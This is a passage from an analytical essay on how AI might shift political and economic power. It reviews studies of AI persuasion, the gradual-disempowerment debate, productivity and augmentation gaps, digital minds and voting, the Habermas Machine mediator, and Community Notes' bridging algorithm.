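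In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable. One conversation would therefore do little lasting damage to public resistance, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of daily conversations would add up. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, much more attention than most campaigns get.

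Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich organisations might get the best systems first. Even if everyone had equal access, the developers could decide which positions their models argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, but only if the developers let their models argue against powerful interests, including the developers themselves.

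### Power that does not come from work

People who do not work can still have political influence. Pensioners produce little that a government can tax, yet politicians rarely dare to cut pensions, because pensioners vote and are well organised. Courts protect people whether or not they have jobs, and churches, landowners and rival companies have their own reasons to resist a small ruling group. Many wealthy people would also lose from extreme concentration of power, so they might support the wider public.

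These protections work because officials and police generally carry out court rulings and election results. If AI did their work, rulings and election results would still be carried out only if the systems followed the law when government orders conflicted with it. Kulveit and colleagues are right that human participation has supported formal rights, but they do not show that it is irreplaceable.

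The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question how quickly any of this could happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to use them are separate steps, and that the last usually takes decades. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and much human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. If so, workers would keep some leverage and institutions would have time to adjust.

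Labour's share of income has not clearly collapsed so far, which fits this view. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research suggests that adoption can be much faster, but an AI developer faces few of the obstacles that a hospital or a court does. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not require rapid change either. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will remain useful in the end, which today's data cannot show.

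*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A war, a recession or a public backlash could interrupt that progress. Local opposition to American data centres is a small example of such a backlash.

Slow change would give people more time to organise but no obvious moment to act. Workers who waited until the harm was clear would have much less bargaining power.

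## People who augment themselves with AI, implants or genetic selection

People might keep more of their bargaining power by making themselves more capable with AI assistance, brain implants or embryo selection. Each could narrow or widen the gaps between people, depending on who can get it and how much it helps people of different abilities.

### Additions, multipliers and access

Suppose Ana completes 10 tasks a day and Ben, who is richer, completes 20.

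| Augmentation | Ana | Ben | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Both complete 10 more tasks | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Both complete 50% more tasks | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| Only Ben completes 50% more tasks | 10 | 30 | 3 |

Suppose Ana completes 10 tasks and Ben completes 20. An augmentation that adds 10 tasks to each person's output reduces the ratio between them from 2 to 1.5. One that multiplies each person's output by 1.5 leaves the ratio at 2 but widens the difference from 10 tasks to 15. If only Ben can afford the multiplier, he completes three times as many tasks as Ana.

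Price therefore matters a great deal, as does an owner's ability to exclude others. Even a cheap tool widens gaps if its owner supplies it to only a few people, whereas a method that anyone can copy soon spreads. Gains that compound are more dangerous than one-time gains. If Ben could use his extra income to raise his output by 5% every year, and Ana could not, his output would grow from twice hers to more than five times hers in twenty years. Over longer periods, the gap also depends on whether Ben's children inherit his advantage.

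### Who gains from AI assistance

Of these three kinds of augmentation, only AI assistance is widely used. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more, while the best agents became only a little faster and their conversations became slightly worse. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The assistant had probably learned the best agents' methods and suggested them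 to the others. If Ben, one of the best agents, resolved twice as many problems per hour as Ana, one of the weaker ones, the assistant would reduce that ratio from 2 to about 1.5. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, also found that an assistant disrupted the work of top performers.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports an experiment in Kenya that had the opposite result. The experiment followed 640 entrepreneurs for five months and gave some of them, chosen at random, a business adviser based on GPT-4. The adviser had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. However, entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, and those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. At those rates, a ratio of 2 between the stronger and weaker groups would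 become about 2.6. Both groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it.

The results probably differ because a shopkeeper needs more judgement than a support agent to use AI's suggestions. A support agent can often send a suggested reply as it stands, so AI can supply skill that a weaker agent lacks. A shopkeeper who reads that she could cut prices or advertise more needs the skill to tell which suggestion suits her shop, and a wrong choice can cost her months of profit.

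AI can reduce the advantage that formal education gives. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues asked 1,174 Argentine adults to work out what had gone wrong in a fictional business and email their boss a solution. Without AI, more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than less educated ones. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.14. When the participants who had used AI then answered questions without it, the gap was 0.20, so the less educated had kept part of their gain. The experiment took about twenty minutes, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

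Beginners may also use AI more without gaining more from it. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) analysed 80 million contributions to open-source software and estimated that AI wrote 41% of the code of the newest American programmers on GitHub, against 28% for the most experienced. Other things being equal, heavier use by beginners would narrow the gap, but Cruces and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Daniotti and others in which the productivity gains went mainly to experienced programmers. Training might help, since *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that teaching people to work with AI made their results less unequal without lowering the average.

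It is unclear whether the gains compound. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews studies of how people performed without AI after working with it, and the effects ranged from clearly harmful to clearly beneficial. The outcome seems to depend on whether the person or the AI did the thinking, but the studies are too small to show the effect on whole populations.

Smaller productivity gaps between workers could also weaken workers as a group. If an AI assistant lets an employer replace an experienced agent with a new one, the experienced agent has less leverage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that firms may respond by hiring more novices or by developing AI that replaces agents altogether. Without wage data, they could not determine who kept the money from the extra productivity.

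### Unequal access to AI

Microsoft estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in developing countries, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Microsoft attributes the gap to unequal access to electricity, internet connections and basic digital skills. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives second-quarter figures of 28.8% and 16.2%. The difference grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio stayed at about 1.8. These estimates come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products, and may miss many people who use AI on other devices.

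They also count someone with a free chatbot and someone with a hundred AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as one user each. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) therefore considers the quality and number of people's agents as well as whether they have any. As agents take over whole tasks, a user's skill may matter less and their budget more. Someone who can pay for a thousand agents can get far more done than someone who can pay for one, and early evidence in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that better agents may also win better deals for their owners.

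Even scientists often use much smaller models than developers build. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), the median model scientists adopted in 2024 was 26 times smaller than the median model developers built that year, up from 1.8 times smaller in 2019. Scientists who used larger models published in higher-impact journals, though they may already have been better funded or more successful.

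### Brain implants

Brain implants are still experimental medical devices. Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, inserts thin electrodes into the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms. Its software turns the signals they pick up into computer commands. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Musk believes humans and machines will eventually become one.

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which causes progressive paralysis, may be eligible. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the agency has approved the trial, not the implant.

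Participants have used Neuralink's implant to move a cursor, type and control a robotic arm. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's own figures. Several participants passed information to the computer at 8 to 10 bits per second, the average range for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers.

A brain implant that controls a computer narrows a very large gap for someone who cannot move their hands. A healthy person, however, would be having brain surgery to do what they can already do with a mouse and keyboard. The implant transmits commands but does not improve memory or reasoning. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists human trials only for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision loss. Implants could widen gaps among healthy people only if they outperformed ordinary devices and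 were safe enough for elective surgery, and none of these trials is designed to show that.

### Embryo selection

Companies already sell embryo selection to healthy people. Parents create several embryos through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a company estimates each embryo's traits with polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Orchid Health calculates only disease risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics predicts still more traits, such as eye colour.

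If parents choose the embryo with the highest score for IQ, the expected gain is roughly

gain = m × 15 × √(s/2)

Here m is how far the best embryo's score should be above the family average, in standard deviations. The standard deviation of IQ is 15, and s is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. We halve s because siblings have only about half as much genetic variance as the whole population. For ten embryos, m is about 1.54, so a score that explained a third of the variation would give a gain of about 9 points. *Embryo selection* treats this as an upper bound and estimates a gain of about 3 points with the best score available in 2016. Scores have probably improved since then, which would put the current gain between 3 and 9 points.

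The number of embryos limits the gain too. With the same score, five embryos would give about 7 points and a hundred about 15. An IVF cycle produces a limited number, but Herasight hopes researchers will learn to make eggs in the laboratory, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Some embryos never lead to a birth, and parents who choose for IQ have less choice over disease risks, so the real gain would be smaller than the formula gives.

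Estimates of the gains from embryo selection can be far too high if they ignore how similar siblings are. A 2021 study by Turley and colleagues, which EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* summarises, put the expected gain in education at 1.55 years of schooling before accounting for this similarity and 0.53 years after. Many geneticists are sceptical of the practice.

Herasight charges up to $50,000, and such screening is illegal in Britain and many other places, according to Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* American parents also pay tens of thousands of dollars for each IVF cycle, which Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, does not cover (Live Science, 2026). Only Ben can therefore afford embryo selection, but the advantage is small, because three IQ points would add little to the power of a family that can already hire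 tutors for its children and experts to manage its money.

The advantage could accumulate over generations. Suppose selection adds 3 points each generation. If selected people had children only with unselected partners, they would pass on half of their advantage, and the family's gain would never exceed 6 points. If they had children only with other selected people, the gain would grow by 3 points per generation and reach 12 after four. Four generations would take about a century, and AI systems that improve AI might change the distribution of power far sooner.

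### Whether the benefits spread

Philosophers disagree about whether enhancement harms people who do not get it. Allen Buchanan argued in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that it can benefit them, much as literacy benefits a whole society by making people more productive and better able to work together. Some enhancements would become more valuable to each person as more people had them. Buchanan's main concern was that poor people might have to wait too long for enhancements, so he favoured policies to spread them quickly.

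In a 2003 essay on genetic enhancement, Nick Bostrom argued that extra height mainly helps a person relative to shorter people, so nobody gains if everyone grows taller. But better health is worth having even if everyone has it, and a more intelligent person may make discoveries that help others. Bostrom suggested that governments could encourage enhancements with wider benefits and subsidise them for poor families.

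The opposing argument is that many of the things people want are positional, meaning their value depends on having more than others. Places at selective universities and seats in a cabinet are examples. The economist Fred Hirsch, who introduced the term in the 1970s, compared competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

The table shows how both sides can be right. When only Ben gets the multiplier, total output rises from 30 tasks to 40, so their customers benefit. But if Ana and Ben were competing for one promotion, and each person's chance equaled their share of output, Ana's chance would fall from 33% to 25%.

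Power is more like a promotion, which one person gets at the expense of others, than like output, which can grow for everyone. A country has only one head of government, and a company has only one controlling stake. Buchanan and Bostrom give good reasons to expect that unenhanced people might live better, but much weaker reasons to expect them to keep their influence.

### Copied minds and equal votes

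Political equality would be harder to maintain if people could copy minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers conscious minds that run on computers, including detailed emulations of human brains. Nobody can build such an emulation today. The median expert in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle.

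If each copy of a digital mind had a vote, a candidate could win by creating copies that would support them. One mind whose copies doubled in number every month would become more than a million in twenty months, enough to outvote a large city. Computing power would be the main limit, so the owners of data centres could decide who had a majority. That majority could then rewrite the laws on property, taxes and voting, which would make the shift in power very hard to reverse.

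Online votes already face a simpler version of this problem, because one person can open many accounts. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) requires a voting system to check that every participant is a real human with only one vote. This check would keep out fake accounts, but also every digital mind, however closely it resembled a human.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. A society could, for example, make a person share a single vote with their copies. Someone with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so copying would bring no electoral advantage. But after twenty years each copy might have its own friends, work and opinions,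 and would still have only a thousandth of a vote.

Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They ask whether favouring humans over such minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. But they think some limits could be fair, because humans would probably accept similar limits if they could duplicate themselves at will.

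Regulating the copying of minds would avoid creating citizens with a fraction of a vote. A government could set quotas, or require anyone who makes a mind to put up enough money to support it. To enforce either rule, it would have to monitor privately owned computers, which would give the monitors considerable power. A country that restricted copying might also fall behind one that used copies as cheap workers.

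Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans could protect their position by creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold human rights and property. A would-be ruler could use the same method to create a majority that wanted to keep him in office.

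## The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for divided groups

AI could also help people settle disputes. An AI mediator works for a whole group and proposes statements or settlements that its members might accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes one such mediator, the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and tested on UK residents. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, according to the paper, proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. His work belongs to the tradition of deliberative democracy, which holds that a collective decision's legitimacy depends on the quality of the reasoning behind it, not just on a count of preferences (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

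### From private opinions to a shared statement

The machine works like a human mediator who meets each party privately before making a proposal. Participants, usually in groups of five, never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group. The model is a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that the researchers trained further on statements earlier participants rated highly.

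A second, smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how much each participant would agree with each draft, based on what that person wrote. The system turns these predictions into one ranking per person and simulates an election using the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. A draft that beats all the others wins. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model may write the same idea several ways.

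The system repeats this procedure to produce several winners, and the participants rank those themselves. They then write private critiques of the top-ranked statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the top-ranked initial statement and the top-ranked revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

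Suppose three residents discuss whether their town should close its high street to cars, and the first model drafts three statements. The second model predicts how strongly each resident would agree, with higher numbers for stronger agreement:

| | A: close it every day | B: close it at weekends | C: keep it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Omar | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Ruth | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Ines and Omar would both rank A first, so A beats each of the other statements by two votes to one. Ruth, who runs a bakery, objects that she needs flour deliveries and that some of her customers cannot walk far. One revised draft would still close the street every day but would let vans in before ten and disabled drivers in at any time. Omar and Ruth prefer this draft to A, so it wins the final choice by two to one.

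Two other counting rules would have chosen B as the first statement. Adding up the scores gives B 15 points and A 14. Going by the least satisfied person also favours B, since Ruth's score is 4 for B and only 1 for A. DeepMind researchers tried rules of both kinds in an earlier version of the system. But adding up scores rewards exaggeration. If Omar wrote so enthusiastically that his predicted score for A rose to 8, A would win with 16 points. Under the Schulze method he would gain nothing, because he already ranks A first.

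Prediction errors can still change the result. If the second model wrongly predicted that Omar preferred B to A, B would win the simulated election. Participants rank only the statements they receive, so they cannot choose a draft that was not sent to them.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in 2023 and used a language model far less capable than those of 2026. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators were amateurs, but they received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

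The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers corrected for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in how fairly the two sets summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine was therefore somewhat better than a trained amateur, but the experiment didn't compare it with professional mediators, and the groups skipped the critique stage.

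Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine ignored them when drafting some of the statements. Participants still preferred the statements that took their critiques into account.

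Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group of five split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points after mediation, as if one person had joined the larger side in one of every five such groups. In one set of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. However, participants said their view had not changed in 60% of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30%.

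Division stayed the same in 75 groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, without a mediator. But in an exploratory analysis, groups also converged after rounds in which the human mediator's statement had won. A good summary of common ground may therefore matter more than whether a machine wrote it.

### How minorities fared

The researchers used software to place each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so they had more than their proportional share of influence because of the critiques. The measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line had a correlation of only 0.64 with its writer's reported level of agreement.

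People's own positions moved the other way, towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%. A council that read only the final statements might think that dissenters had done well and miss this shift. The majority may have had better arguments, so the shift need not mean that anyone felt pressure to conform. The researchers found no sign that people moved towards the majority merely because they saw more statements on its side.

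Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website. For a virtual citizens' assembly, the researchers and the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for three weekly one-hour sessions, in groups that all discussed the same nine questions. Division fell again, and on five questions opinion shifted in the same direction across groups:

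| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is clear for the first two shifts and marginal for the others. Views on Brexit did not change. A simple political slant in the model would not explain all the shifts, since some were towards the left and one was towards national pride. The researchers also found no significant link between which way the machine's statements leaned and which way groups moved.

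The researchers took their final measurements immediately after the discussions, so the shifts may not have lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on AI persuasion, most of the effect on people's policy views faded after the conversations.

### Participation, equality and deliberation at scale

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to combine mass participation, political equality and thoughtful deliberation. A national vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but does not require them to think the issues through. Online forums let many people argue, but organised groups can dominate them. A citizens' assembly can give a few hundred people an equal hearing and time to reflect, but leaves everyone else out. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use the Habermas Machine to ask whether AI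 could ease this trilemma.

AI's clearest advantage is in participation. No human mediator could combine a thousand written opinions, whereas a recent language model can read them all at once. But the result might be bland, and nobody could easily check whether the machine had invented some of the opinions. Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for common ground within each group of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could at least compare their own table's statement with what its ten members had written.

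Such a scheme would give power to whoever assigned the seats. If each stage adopted its majority's view, six people at each of six tables in six of the ten groups, or 216 of the 1,000 residents, could decide the outcome. The machine looks for compromises instead of counting majorities, so the result might not be that extreme, but random seating would still be sensible.

Some people may also be unwilling to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show them what an AI mediator can produce, so some might change their minds after using one. But if sceptics stayed away, the machine would present common ground among people who like AI as common ground among the public.

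Equality depends on the second model being equally accurate for everyone. It may be less accurate for people who do not write standard English, and people over 65 were under-represented in its training data. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them make corrections. They also point out that the system relies on people being sincere. Participants who learned that critiques increase the minority's weight might exaggerate their objections. They had little reason to do this in the experiments, because no policy depended on the outcome, but they would have more reason to in a real planning dispute.

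Deliberation also requires good information, but the machine does not check facts. If four of five people believe a false claim about immigration, their statement may repeat it in clear and balanced prose. The virtual assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear. Tessler and colleagues propose adding an AI adviser that answers questions from a balanced set of sources, but whoever chose the sources could influence the discussion before anyone wrote an opinion. Participants might not notice, since people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments largely could not tell which of the persuaders' claims were false.

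A newer model would not necessarily solve these problems. Chinchilla, which was specially trained for this role, performed better in it than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger, newer model that had only been given instructions. The simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark with a similar result, in which picking the best of several AI answers worked far better than having several models deliberate. Today's models would probably write better drafts, but they might be no better at predicting what a particular person would accept.

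### Whether agreement is the right aim

Critics doubt that deliberation should aim at agreement. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can be beneficial but argues that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and about moral inclusivity. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, thinks the machine's designers misunderstood Habermas. In his reading, people must be open to agreement to reason together but need not reach it, and Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable". A discussion can be worthwhile because it shows that two positions are irreconcilable, whereas the machine always has to produce a statement.

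Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, which gives a later vote or negotiation a clear agenda. This is a good answer in principle, but the system selects drafts that people are likely to rank highly. A draft that describes the dispute accurately could lose to a vaguer one that each side can interpret in its own way.

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* adds that the designers built the system to produce convergence and also judged its success by convergence. This is only partly right, because they trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse and measured people's positions separately. But treating convergence as an improvement is a value judgement, because a group that moves from a three-to-two split to unanimity scores better even if the minority was right.

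In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that people who write to a machine in isolation are not deliberating. They may accept a compromise in wording without coming to trust or understand one another, which Tessler and colleagues acknowledge could make an agreement harder to carry out. The 2024 study did not measure trust or understanding. However, someone who fears the neighbours' disapproval may be more honest when writing privately to a machine. Skipping the meeting would probably do more harm to a condominium board, whose members must work together for years, than to strangers in a national consultation.

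People may also defer to the machine because they think it is neutral. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's response to the study, in which they suspect that participants may trust the machine because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. Participants did know that an algorithm had written the group statements. Views also converged after successful human statements, which suggests that faith in machines does not fully explain the convergence, although it might still have increased it.

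The choice of ranking method is political. In the high street example, the rule determined whether Ruth's strong objection mattered in the first round, and no experiment can show which rule is fair. With the Habermas Machine, people can at least see which rule was used. If an ordinary chatbot summarised the same three opinions, nobody would know how much weight it had given to Ruth's. Palomo Hernández objects to treating fairness as the best way to satisfy people's existing preferences, when deliberation should help them work out what to prefer. He calls the system's logic utilitarian. That label fits the earlier version, which added up scores, better than the 2024 version, which counts rankings, but his argument does not depend on the difference.

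### What a shared text leaves unsettled

A group can endorse a statement and still disagree about money. Ines, Omar and Ruth might all accept that "the town should support shops that lose trade", while Ruth expects €20,000 a year and Ines expects the council to pay €2,000. They would still have to settle the sum, who pays it and what happens if sales recover.

As in the courtyard, the terms would depend on the disagreement point, because Ruth can hold out for more money only if the council needs her consent to close the street. The Habermas Machine's predictions don't account for this, and because the machine works for the whole group, nobody in the process bargains on Ruth's behalf. Tessler and colleagues describe its statements as proposals that people can reject, and expect existing negotiation practices to handle the details of high-stakes agreements.

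The machine is therefore better suited to drafting a shared position than to dividing something scarce. Agreeing on principles can still make bargaining easier, because Ines will find it harder to refuse any payment after she has endorsed one. But a government could use the shared statement to claim public support for a policy whose costs the participants never discussed.

### Who picks the question, the participants and the model

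DeepMind's researchers controlled the agenda in their experiments. They wrote 175 sample questions, used a language model to generate 10,000 more, and removed those they thought might provoke offensive comments or fail to stimulate diverse discussion. Palomo Hernández contrasts this with the political theorist Robert Dahl's principle that the members of a democratic association should decide what it discusses. He observes that the samples included horoscopes but not the regulation of large technology companies. He acknowledges that a group could give the machine its own questions, so this is a fault of the experiments more than of the system.

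Control over the question's wording would matter even in a local dispute. "Should we close the high street to cars?" leads to a different discussion from "How should we make the high street safer?", because the second question allows for lower speed limits or a new crossing. If the council picks the wording, it can exclude those options without changing the machine's calculations. It can also decide whether people who shop in the street but live elsewhere take part.

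The choice of model raises a similar problem at a larger scale. Palomo Hernández suspects that research of this kind serves Google's interests by making AI look beneficial and weakening demands for regulation. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) extends the criticism to the wider enthusiasm for using AI in citizens' assemblies. A company's motives are a good reason not to let it run public consultations on its own regulation, though they don't determine whether its experiments are sound. Google doesn't have to be in charge, since DeepMind has published its questions and data, and others could build a similar system from ordinary chatbots. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and operate one.

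Zaghouani proposes ways to restrain the operator. Software would link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, and test each link by regenerating the clause without that contribution. Each participant could challenge at least three clauses per round, with extra challenges for people whose views had little support. Before the discussion, participants' representatives and the organisers would sign limits on how much weight the system could give to agreement and to diversity. Nothing would become final until people ratified it, and they could veto it.

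These rules are still only a design. They would let Ruth find out whether her objection had influenced the text and contest a clause that misrepresented it, but she could change the question only if the residents also had the right to set the agenda.

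## Community Notes and Polis, which reward agreement across opposed groups

Unlike the Habermas Machine, which writes new statements for a group, a bridging algorithm selects statements people have already written that win support from those who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where contributors propose short corrections to misleading posts. Polis, a tool for public consultations, applies a similar idea to policy.

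### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X does not ask about their politics. Its algorithm works out who tends to disagree with whom by fitting a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency is how readily a person calls notes helpful. Viewpoints are positions on a line with zero in the middle, so the last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, then judges the note mainly by its quality score. That score measures support that viewpoint and leniency cannot explain, and nobody at X checks the note against the facts.

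Suppose the overall mean is 0.2 and 100 people of average leniency rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint of −1 and twenty have a viewpoint of +1.

| | Average rating, larger camp | Average rating, smaller camp | Average of all ratings | Note's viewpoint | Note's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |

Note A would win an ordinary vote, but the model attributes much of its support to a shared viewpoint. It predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 from the larger camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 from the smaller one. Both camps like note B equally, so the model counts all of B's support above the overall mean as quality. X requires a score of at least 0.40, so it would publish B and not A. In this example, another thousand enthusiastic ratings from the larger camp would not change A's score.

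The real algorithm also penalises large values, to keep a few ratings from having too much influence. The penalty is five times as heavy for quality as for viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes support to viewpoint wherever possible.

The threshold for publishing a note is still 0.40, as it was in *Birdwatch* (2022), the research paper from the pilot programme. A note that scores at least 0.40 is "currently rated helpful", one with a low enough score is "currently rated not helpful", and anything in between "needs more ratings". *Birdwatch* and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (November 2026) put the lower threshold at −0.08, but *Gaming Consensus* (2026), by Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, puts it at −0.05.

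However, X has added other conditions. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes extra models for particular topics and groups, and a rule that a note's own viewpoint must be within 0.5 of the centre. According to Selvam and colleagues, a note also needs at least four helpful ratings from each side.

### Good notes that come late or never appear

Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on the subject that researchers have checked most closely. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Notes about a new election rumour could well be less accurate, because there may be no official source yet.

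Notes also reduce the spread of the posts they correct. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* examined 237,180 posts and found that displaying a note cut reposts by 61.2%. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, by a separate team, found that notes cut reposts by 46.1% and likes by 44.1% in the spring of 2023. The two teams used different methods but got similar results for the same months, so the effect is probably real.

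These reductions begin only once the note appears. If a post would get 80% of its reposts before then, a 61% cut in the remainder prevents about 12% of the total. In a field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), the median successful note by a human writer took 5.9 hours to be rated helpful.

Most proposed notes don't earn helpful status. Of the 1.85 million notes proposed by January 2025, 7.9% had helpful status and 88.1% still needed more ratings, according to Selvam and colleagues. Andreou and Sirivianos put the published share at 10.85% in data from June 2026, but they excluded notes with fewer than five ratings from their model, which may explain some of the difference. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that having a note published leads its author to write more, so a low publication rate could eventually lead writers to give up and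 reduce the supply of notes.

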